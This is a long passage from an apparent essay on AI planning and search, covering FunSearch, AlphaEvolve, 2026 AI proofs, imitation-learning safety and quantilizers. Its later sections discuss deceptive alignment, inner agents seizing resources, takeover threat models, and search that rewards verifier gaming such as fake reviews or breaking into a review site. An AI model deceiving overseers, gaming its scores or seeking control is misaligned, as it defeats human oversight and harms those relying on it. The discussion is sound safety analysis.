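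The search relies on accurate value estimates, which the network learned from chess programs such as Stockfish. No comparable program exists for business plans, and Schultz and colleagues call it an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation.

### How FunSearch found 512 points

Some problems have no good value function for unfinished answers but have a quick way of scoring finished ones. *Evolutionary program search* suits these problems because it improves finished programs bit by bit. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced one such system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*. Here, a cap set is a collection of lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians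 want to know how large a cap set can be.

The researchers wrote a short program that builds a cap set greedily, repeatedly adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. They had FunSearch improve only the priority function, which at first gave every list the same priority.

FunSearch then repeats a loop. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring those with high scores and short code, and puts them in a file with the weaker one first. A language model continues the file with a third version. The model never trains on the problem. It only samples code, but the file looks like a record of a programmer's steady improvements, so another improvement is a natural continuation. An evaluator runs the new function and counts the lists in the cap set that the function builds. If the function works, it joins the pool used for later prompts.

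FunSearch maintains several separate populations, or "islands", to keep the pool varied. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before, using around a million samples. The priority function that produced it depended partly on whether a list has the same digit in mirrored positions, such as second from the start and second from the end. The researchers simplified the code by hand to get an explicit description of the set. The set shares some properties with the Hill cap, a known optimal set for lists of six digits. Mathematicians can therefore understand the result, even though none had proposed it.

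This find was lucky in that only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, but drawing a complete solution from the original prompt would be far less likely. Suppose a good function takes five improvements in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 once the previous one is in the prompt. Drawing all five at once would take about 10¹⁵ samples, while keeping each improvement as it appears would take about 5,000. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this "cumulative innovation". It is another form of step-by-step checking, in which every step is a finished program with a score. It works only if each intermediate version scores better than the one before, so it still can't find a solution that looks worse until the last change.

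The same loop found a new rule for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. FunSearch's rule is also easy to understand. It uses the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise usually picks one with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that never get filled. On a simulated set of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new rule used only 0.03% more.

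### Programs that search

AlphaEvolve, the system that modelled the rock-paper-scissors players, is FunSearch's successor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines, where FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and that it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. One of its programs found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, which had been the best general method for 56 years, takes 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

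The most important change for the question of human-typical plans is that the language model in AlphaEvolve often writes programs that search for an answer, instead of writing the answer itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this "search mode". Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best mathematical construction so far, and it is scored on the quality of what it finds. A single call to the model can thus produce a program that checks millions of candidates. Programs that explore broadly tend to score best early on, and later ones make fine adjustments.

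The cap of n doesn't apply to the result, because the model didn't sample it. A person might well have written the search program, which makes random changes and keeps the good ones, but the program could return a list of numbers that nobody would think of. Georgiev and colleagues found the evolved search programs hard to interpret, although people could sometimes learn from the constructions. One construction, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors. A model that samples only human-typical programs can therefore produce exotic plans if it is allowed to run the programs.

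Later work has applied the approach more widely. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve to find grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush reported in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* that teams of AI agents had improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* adds that the agents ran on Gemini 4 and proved their algorithms correct in the proof-checking language Lean.

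### Proposals: new ideas or better settings?

A search can reach a higher score without finding a new idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs covered five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and programming, and each lasted 100 rounds. A language model classified every change to the code, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand.

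The models most often adjusted numbers in an existing program. Changes to a program's basic structure were rarer, but the odds that they raised the score were about 1.5 times as high. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. The chain of changes from the first program to the best one was usually four to six steps long, so most of the search went into branches that didn't lead to the best program.

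Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned the numbers in them with a standard optimization method, using just 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. So the later rounds did little that a tuning program couldn't do, and any new ideas had mostly appeared by the middle. These runs were far shorter than the ones that produced the famous results, and the models were smaller than the best of 2026, so the proportions may differ for longer runs or larger models.

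The researchers repeated the prompts behind 36 improvements ten times each. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but a typical repeat recovered 76% of the score. Many different programs seem able to achieve most of a gain once the prompt contains the right starting point.

Search can gain more from varied proposals than from better ones. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only their strongest model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model suggested different approaches. On a harder problem, however, the cheaper model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

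### Verifiers: what the search is told to want

Best-of-n and similar methods find whatever plans the verifier rewards. Suppose one plan in a million solves a problem and one in a thousand passes the verifier without solving it. Then about 999 of every 1,000 plans that pass don't solve the problem. Improving that ratio requires a better verifier, because drawing more plans leaves it unchanged.

Pelleriti and colleagues found mistakes of this sort in programming contests, where systems could see a public score but hidden tests decided the real one. On at least 30% of their problems, two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests after improving their public score. On one problem, one system's winning program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system lost 1,610 points even though its public score had gone up.

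The score also has to guide the search. FunSearch works best if a slightly better program gets a slightly better score. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because a proof that almost works is hard to grade. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes does poorly without a smooth score. They got around this for one problem by combining systems. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, the reasoning system Deep Think proved that it works, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean.

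Writing a good scoring function can take a lot of work. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve was sensitive to the scoring function. It had at most two minutes per run, and its results were weaker than a bound people had already proved. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who supplied part of the plan themselves, spending many months discovering the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

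How quickly a plan can be tested also matters for the arguments about AI risk. The restaurant owner would have to wait months to find out whether better-trained staff raise the rating, but an attempt to break into the review site succeeds or fails immediately. An automated search could therefore improve the break-in thousands of times before the honest plan produced a single result. Where honest plans are slow to test, search may be more likely to find harmful ones, even if the honest ones would work better in the end.

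### The price of thinking longer

The resources a search needs vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound on one simple problem with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model, while Novikov and colleagues consider it practical to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. Running more searches in parallel gives results sooner but uses more computing in total.

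Reasoning models also use extra computation every time they write a long chain of thought. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from this longer reasoning. Training did improve answers of a fixed length, but in Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, its larger effect was to let models make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. On a mathematics contest, 100 times as much reasoning raised scores from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimated that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every request.

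These estimates are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis of the main charts, and Ord extended the trend from one company's models to everyone's. Ord also expected progress from added computing power to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical discoveries of 2026. The split between the two sources of improvement could still be about right, because companies may have paid for much more reasoning.

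If this is right, a trained model might reach an unusual plan mainly because it reasons long enough to find one. Cutting its reasoning short should then bring back the usual plans. If training had instead made the unusual plan likely in itself, the model should still reach it with less reasoning. Researchers could test this by limiting the length of the reasoning and comparing the model's plans as well as its scores.

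PlanSearch raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result over 200 attempts by 21 percentage points, but it raised the result of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, only from 90.8% to 91.3%. Long reasoning may already have supplied most of the ideas that the outside search was meant to add, although a score above 90% also leaves little room for improvement.

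## Were the mathematical discoveries of 2026 human-typical?

Proofs are useful test cases because experts and computers can check them, and people who have spent years on a problem can judge whether they would have found the proof. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026. The most informative case is the unit distance problem, which an internal OpenAI model solved in May. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the model's proof and includes an opinion of it from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

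### Points at distance one

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1, and counting neighbours this way counts each pair twice.

Erdős got more unit distances from the grid by choosing a longer distance that occurs more often, then shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1. We can find such distances by writing the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers, and multiplying two of them also multiplies their distances from the origin. Some ordinary primes factor into Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor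 of 13 gives points such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, both of which are √65 from the origin. Rotating and reflecting the grid gives 16 such points in total, and each new prime of this kind doubles that number.

| Primes used | Distance before shrinking | Partners of each inner point |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 5, 13 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 33 | 32 |
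| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 179 | 64 |

The distance grows much faster than the number of partners, so the grid has to be very large before extra primes help. The method gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, every large enough set has fewer than n^1.001 pairs. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is roughly n^(4/3).

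Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, thinks it is fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

### A different number system

The OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by replacing the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A *number field* contains all the fractions plus some extra numbers, such as i or √5, and you can add, subtract, multiply and divide inside it. Its *degree* is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its members. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, because each member a + bi is specified by two fractions, a and b.

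A single ordinary prime has many factors in the right kind of field. Alon and colleagues use the prime 101 and fields of degree 2f in which it splits into f pairs of factors. Either factor can be chosen from each pair, as with 2 + i and 2 − i, so the number of combinations multiplies as the degree grows, without any new primes. The choices also yield steps of length 1. For example, dividing the Gaussian number 2 + i by its mirror image 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is exactly 1 from the origin.

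A field of degree 2f gives a grid in 2f dimensions, so the proof projects a bounded piece of that grid onto a plane. Projection usually changes distances, but in these fields a step that has length 1 in one such projection has length 1 in all of them.

Larger fields have costs. Factorization is less tidy, so only some of the choices give usable steps, and the grid can become sparse. A theory named after Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplies an endless sequence of fields, called a *class field tower*, in which these costs grow no faster than a fixed number to the power f. The choices can then outgrow the costs. If the set has at most A^f points and each point has on average at least B^f partners, with A and B fixed and B above 1, then

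partners per point ≥ B^f ≥ n^(log B / log A)

If A were 1,000 and B were 2, for example, the number of pairs would grow at least as fast as n^1.1. The simple version in the companion paper actually adds only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ to the exponent, and OpenAI (2026) credits the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin with a refinement that adds 0.014. Even with the refinement, making the set 10¹⁰⁰ times larger guarantees each point only about 25 times as many partners. But any fixed improvement is enough to refute the conjecture.

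### Why had nobody found it?

Much of the proof was already in print. The method for producing many steps of length 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with better properties than the proof needs. Other mathematicians had used such towers to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes, where grids in many dimensions arise naturally. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

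Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, called the construction a natural generalization of the grid, with the benefit of hindsight. Bloom listed four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find it:

1. Spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. Seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said it was true.
3. Believe that other number fields might improve the grid, and spend significant time exploring them.
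4. Know enough class field theory to see that existing results about towers would finish the job.

Suppose one in ten mathematicians meets the first condition, and one in ten of those who meet each condition also meets the next. Then one in 10,000 mathematicians could have found the proof, or one in 1,000 of those who worked on the problem. These numbers are invented, but the real fractions must have been low, since nobody found the construction in almost 80 years.

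Sawin explained why someone who thought of using a bigger field could still have missed the improvement. The natural approach is to pick one field and let the grid grow, as Erdős did. Every choice gives Erdős's growth rate again, so nothing suggests that the field matters. The improvement appears only if you keep the size of the grid's window fixed and let the field's degree grow.

Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample along these lines, using a family of fields of bounded degree. Tsimerman had also considered increasing the degree, but described it as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. The construction can be set up in many ways, and it is hard to keep any intuition about which will work. Tsimerman suspects AI has an advantage here because it can keep trying difficult approaches for longer without being overwhelmed.

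Daniel Litt suggested two reasons why a famous problem might have a fairly short solution that everyone missed, and both apply here. The people working on it may have settled on a wrong belief, or the solution may need ideas from a field they don't know.

Whether all this makes the proof an exotic plan depends on how one describes the task. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled experts like the paper's authors to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time the authors spent studying the model's. The plan would have been fairly typical for those experts if they had been given that assignment, but nobody had a reason to give it to them.

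### Counting the hints

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who works on automatic theorem proving, described a way to measure this kind of difficulty. Imagine giving experts a sequence of hints, written as briefly as possible in bits, until they can reconstruct the proof. A first attempt at a score is

difficulty = 2^k + t

where k is the number of bits in the hints and t is the time the experts then need. The term 2^k is there because experts without hints could try every sequence of k bits.

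For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This would normally be one bit long, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers thinks a hint should count for more when it contradicts what experts believe. If they gave the conjecture a 3% chance of being false, the hint would be about 5 bits (log₂ of 1/0.03). The second hint is to generalize Erdős's grid, which mathematicians do so routinely that the hint should be short. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. More hints might be needed, but Gowers's impression is that their total length is fairly short.

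This helps explain how a plan can be both exotic and findable by a long search. With 15 bits of hints there are about 33,000 sequences to try, and with 40 bits there are about a trillion. But a model with the relevant mathematical knowledge could reject most wrong sequences early, because they would look hopeless.

Gowers at first misheard that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a disproof, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea, while a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things. In what Gowers called wild speculation, Gowers guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer sequence of hints. Hints are also hard to measure fairly once the solution is known, because every step then looks more natural.

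### What the model wrote on the way

OpenAI describes the solver as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. No outside program guided it through proof strategies, whereas AlphaEvolve uses a program to guide its model's search for constructions. OpenAI gave the solver a collection of Erdős's problems, and it produced this proof in one go. People then improved the presentation with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

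OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, noted that most of it consisted of attempts to build a counterexample. The model tried many ideas from different parts of mathematics and moved on quickly, until it reached the crucial one, which it worked out methodically. In one passage that Alon and colleagues quote, the model wrote that number fields "deserve a closer look" because the best arrangements might come from number systems of enormous degree, and that degree could be a source of counterexamples.

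The model considers several candidates in its reasoning, drops most of them and pursues one, which looks much more like explicit search than the shallow comparisons in the four-in-a-row games did. As in those games, reading the text can't prove that the written evaluations determined the choice. Gowers suggested that a lot of additional thinking may take place behind each step the model writes. The abridgement may also leave out dead ends that would show how efficient the search was.

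The model didn't always make the choices an expert would. It used several primes where one is enough, and a type of tower that makes the notation harder. Shankar still called the result a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one.

### Seventeen million lines

More famous problems were solved in the autumn. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three November results by how far people had digested them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on all three with AI.

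Two of the results show that solutions to equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, even with no outside force. For the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction, the proof computes an approximate solution with the right shape, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this one of the expected paths, so the overall plan was human-typical and the achievement was carrying it out.

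The third result is the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics until Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the hypothesis is that the distribution of the prime numbers never strays too far from an expected pattern. Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

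It is harder to say whether the plan for this proof was Claude's or Alpöge's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge set the direction, which was to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and apply them to the primes, so in Gowers's terms Claude had an expert supplying hints.

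Claude did much more than fill in details, though. The proof relies on *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of about √x lifts to handle the primes up to x, so the primes up to a million require about a thousand lifts in a row. Alpöge expected other mathematicians to find this astonishing. The central idea of the unit distance proof is similar, because it lets the degree of a field, which people usually keep fixed, grow without limit. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but both fit Tsimerman's idea that a model will persist with constructions that people find too unwieldy to attempt.

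### Unreadable or exotic?

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But a proof's length is a poor guide to whether it is alien to human thinking. If someone wrote out the errands plan footstep by footstep, it would fill hundreds of pages, but it might still be a human-typical plan that leaves the fish until last.

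Some of the proof's length is clearly avoidable. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version was about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge bets most of it is unnecessary. Alpöge had first said it was more than 250,000 pages, which Landymore reports was a joke. A shortened proof existed within five days of the announcement.

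The outline is also much easier to follow than the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how far a certain sum over the primes can rise, across ranges that start arbitrarily late. If the hypothesis were false in one direction, the sum would exceed that limit somewhere, and a known symmetry rules out the other direction. Number theorists would recognise this strategy, so anything exotic is more likely to be in the estimate, which uses the chains of theta lifts.

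In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein (2026) tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove. People can't say how surprising that part of the argument is until they understand it.

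In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics, with Claude's help. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, effectively 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov.

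Specialists also describe the proof as broad. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. But the map is rough, since Zador isn't a mathematician and the sorting relied largely on the names of files and results. It also describes only the finished proof, so it can't show whether the breadth came from a search through thousands of combinations or from a model that has learned which distant results tend to be useful together.

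A proof that people can read isn't necessarily typical either. In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem in a five-page paper. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation keeps at least one line through the origin in place. The problem is whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where the subspace that stays in place could be larger than a line.

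Claude constructed a transformation of a Hilbert space with no closed subspace that it maps into itself, other than the origin alone and the whole space. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted the proof. Mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces, so looking for one in a Hilbert space was an obvious plan. Even so, few people may have tried this particular construction, and the proof is only five pages long, so experts have a good chance of finding out.

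The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people understanding, which the Lean code so far does not. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from proofs. But a plan can work without anyone understanding it, so whether AI can find exotic plans doesn't depend on this definition of proof.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar order

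Byrnes thinks results like these depart less from human thinking than they appear to, because experts can understand them with concepts they already have. The unit distance proof supports this view. Litt was quickly convinced that it was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks a reader with one or two semesters of graduate number theory could follow the simplified argument, which is only a few pages long.

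Other mathematicians put more weight on the ideas. Shankar wrote that the proof shows current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses to OpenAI's October release. In it, Roman Sauer says the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use one of his favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used the trick in unexpected places himself, but still called the solutions deeply creative.

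These judgements are compatible because Byrnes is asking whether people would need new concepts to understand the result, while Shankar and Sauer are responding to the choice of which known ideas to combine. Understanding a combination is much easier than proposing it, as Tsimerman pointed out when warning against calling a finished proof obvious. Sauer's trick was in the literature, so a model could learn it from human text, but nobody had thought to apply it to those two problems.

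Anthropic similarly described an earlier Claude result, a by-product of a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. If most of the 2026 discoveries work this way, they support Byrnes's claim that models get their concepts from people, but they also show that a model can use those concepts to make plans people wouldn't.

AlphaGo's move 37, which Yates compares to the Riemann proof, seems more like the unit distance proof. Number theorists already knew about the towers, had little reason to try them on points in a plane, and followed the argument soon after they saw it. They have not yet fully followed the Riemann proof.

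### Does this carry over to other plans?

The unit distance proof is a clear counterexample to the claim that a model trained on human text can only produce plans people would have proposed, but we can't infer from it how often models produce exotic plans that work. Litt notes that the best independent results have come from running models on lists of problems, of which they solved only some, so the successes are a selected group. Wood adds that this result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

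The result also doesn't show that imitating human text was enough to find the proof. OpenAI calls the solver a reasoning model, and such models are usually trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning. No base model has been shown to find the proof, and one that closely matched human text would reproduce the human belief that the conjecture was true.

Mathematics suits this sort of planning unusually well. A failed idea wastes only computing time, and the problem doesn't change between attempts. The model also has all the facts it needs to work out whether a step is right. A plan for a business or a government depends on how people will react, which reasoning can't establish for certain. That uncertainty adds up over a long plan, whereas the planner can recheck every step of a proof until almost no doubt remains.

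It is also easier to persuade people than to pass a proof checker. Wood expects that AI will often find it easier to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. Even a formal check can miss an incorrect proof if the code it checks doesn't match the written argument. One paper that Torres summarizes found this mismatch in the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's earlier Navier-Stokes result, so checking the code did little to verify the written proof. Outside mathematics, people often have only a persuasive document to evaluate before they act on a plan.

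Bloom's conditions, however, also occur outside mathematics. In medicine, law or engineering, people give up on options because a respected figure dismissed them, because the necessary knowledge belongs to another profession, or because working them out would be tedious. A model that has wide knowledge and can do tedious work could propose many such options. Some would be good ideas that people had overlooked, but others would be ideas people had rejected for reasons nobody wrote down. In mathematics, a model can usually tell these apart by trying to finish the proof.

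## Does staying close to human plans make a planner safe?

A planner that stayed close to what people typically do would seldom propose an option that people had rejected for reasons nobody wrote down. Researchers have developed several versions of this idea, from plain imitation to a search limited to a fixed distance from typical human behavior. Their safety depends on how dangerous the human plans are and how strongly the system selects among them.

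### Why an imitator shouldn't take over the world

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people should be very unlikely to take total control over humanity and allow human extinction. No person has ever gained such control, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would therefore be a bad imitation of a person on both counts, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people.

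Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, three of which involve a goal-directed process forming inside the imitator. Predicting people well requires deciding what to compute. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that whatever makes those decisions would aim for accurate predictions, and might seize control of the world's resources to get them. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process has only ever affected the computation it belongs to. They argue that the simplest model of its own effects therefore covers nothing after the prediction is finished, so the process has no reason to consider the outside world.

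Yudkowsky later argued that a model able to simulate people pursuing goals must itself contain the ability to pursue goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simulated plan is only a set of values in a computer's memory. Something would still have to take the planned actions, such as sending emails or spending money, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain why any part of the imitator would take them.

A third possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which an inner agent imitates people during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that this agent's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of another part of the network that does the imitating. Because that job requires no intelligence, training would tend to replace the agent with something simpler or use its connections for something more useful. They admit that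 this argument isn't conclusive, partly because some networks use the same connections for several jobs.

The other objections are about what an imitator might infer from its data. One is that it might learn the rule "do this as well as possible" instead of "do this as a person would", because the first may be simpler. But the data contradict that rule, since nobody in them has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. Another is that the imitator might consider the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert harmful mistakes. But those beings would have had to choose our world to copy, so an explanation that describes our world directly is simpler.

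The last objection is that an imitator might believe it is continuing a story about a superintelligence and act out the ending. Cohen and Hutter reply that the story's human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful continuation would contain only a fictional takeover. Their reply holds only if the model does nothing but imitate, because a model that has also learned from its own successes might know something the author doesn't.

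A commenter on the paper objected that we have no data on what people would do with the power to dominate everyone else, and that some would surely use it. Another replied that there would be many imitators and none would gain such power overnight. The objection weakens the first half of the argument, because people may have failed to take over the world only because they lacked the means. It weakens the second half less, because most people who want to rule the world would want others to be alive in it.

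### What more computing power does to an imitator

Millidge's distinction between direct and amortized optimization leads to a similar conclusion about larger models. Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer can choose something arbitrarily far from anything it chose before, whereas an amortized optimizer uses the extra power to match its data more closely. If harmful acts are rare in the data, a model that matches the data more closely should be safer, because the main danger is that the model overestimates how probable those acts are.

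Suppose people would propose breaking into the review site 0.1% of the time, and a badly fitted model does so 0.5% of the time. Better training should bring the model's rate down towards 0.1%, but not below it, because this kind of training only fits the model more closely to what people would do.

Millidge makes an exception for problems where the best way to predict the solution is to compute it. On such problems, training might produce a search inside the network, and developers who assumed the model only imitates would overestimate its safety. A network's limited depth makes a powerful internal search unlikely. But a model can imitate human trial and error in its written reasoning for far longer than any person would, and it could arrive at a plan that nobody has written.

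### Choosing from the top 1%

Most people who ask for a plan want one that is better than average. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to provide such plans while limiting the danger. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as one that weights each plan by how likely a person is to carry it out. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

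If q is 1%, every plan within the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. Write γ(y) for the trusted probability of plan y and Q(y) for the quantilizer's. Then

Q(y) ≤ γ(y) / q

for every plan. If c(y) is the harm that plan y does, and is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(y) × c(y)

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would cause. Suppose one plan does a million units of harm, people would choose it with probability 10⁻⁶, and all other plans are harmless. Imitating people causes 1 unit of harm on average. With q at 1%, the plan's probability is at most 10⁻⁴, so the average harm is at most 100 units. If the harmful plan has the highest score, a maximizer always chooses it and causes a million units of harm.

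Best-of-n selection has a similar cap, but Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee, because it applies the whole permitted increase to the plans with the highest scores.

The restaurant example shows what the guarantee provides. The trusted distribution is human habit, and the score is the chance of reaching a rating of 4.5.

| Fraction kept (q) | Harmless plans | Free desserts | Fake reviews | Break-in | Success | Average harm |
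|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 85% | 12% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 38% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 70% | 24% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 63% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 82% | 19 |

The chance of the break-in, which a maximizer would always choose, stays at 10% or less. But at q = 1%, the owner nearly always buys fake reviews and can no longer get an honest plan.

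### Where the cap stops helping

Plans with fake reviews dominate the selection because the trusted distribution wasn't safe. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on how we specify that distribution. A hundredfold increase in the risk of a harm is tolerable when people almost never cause it, but not when 3% of them would.

The bound also covers only harms, not benefits that the score leaves out. Once q falls to 50%, the owner's options no longer include training the staff, even though training might have made the waiters' lives easier. Imitation would have kept that benefit by choosing training as often as humans do, even if nobody had noticed the benefit.

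Repeated use causes a different problem. Suppose a quantilizer with q at 1% makes 10,000 separate decisions, each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing the harmful plan, which is 100 times the human rate. The chance of producing that plan at least once is 63%, compared with 1% for people making the same decisions. The cap weakens even faster if the decisions are steps in one plan, because each step can multiply the likelihood of a particular sequence by up to 100. After ten steps, that sequence can be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was among people.

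Developers could avoid this by ranking complete sequences and quantilizing only once. The hundredfold cap would then apply to the entire project, but so would the limit on improvement. Choosing from the top 1% provides less than 7 bits of selection, which is little for a year of work. Picking the best of 100 complete human attempts would provide roughly the same amount.

Harms can also be correlated across planners. Taylor's paper gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash. Suppose 1% of investors would sell everything on a given morning. Out of a million people, 10,000 sell, and the market absorbs the sales. If a million quantilizers all rank selling first and use q = 1%, all of them sell at once. Prices collapse because the sales happen together, even though no single sale is a hundred times as harmful as a human's.

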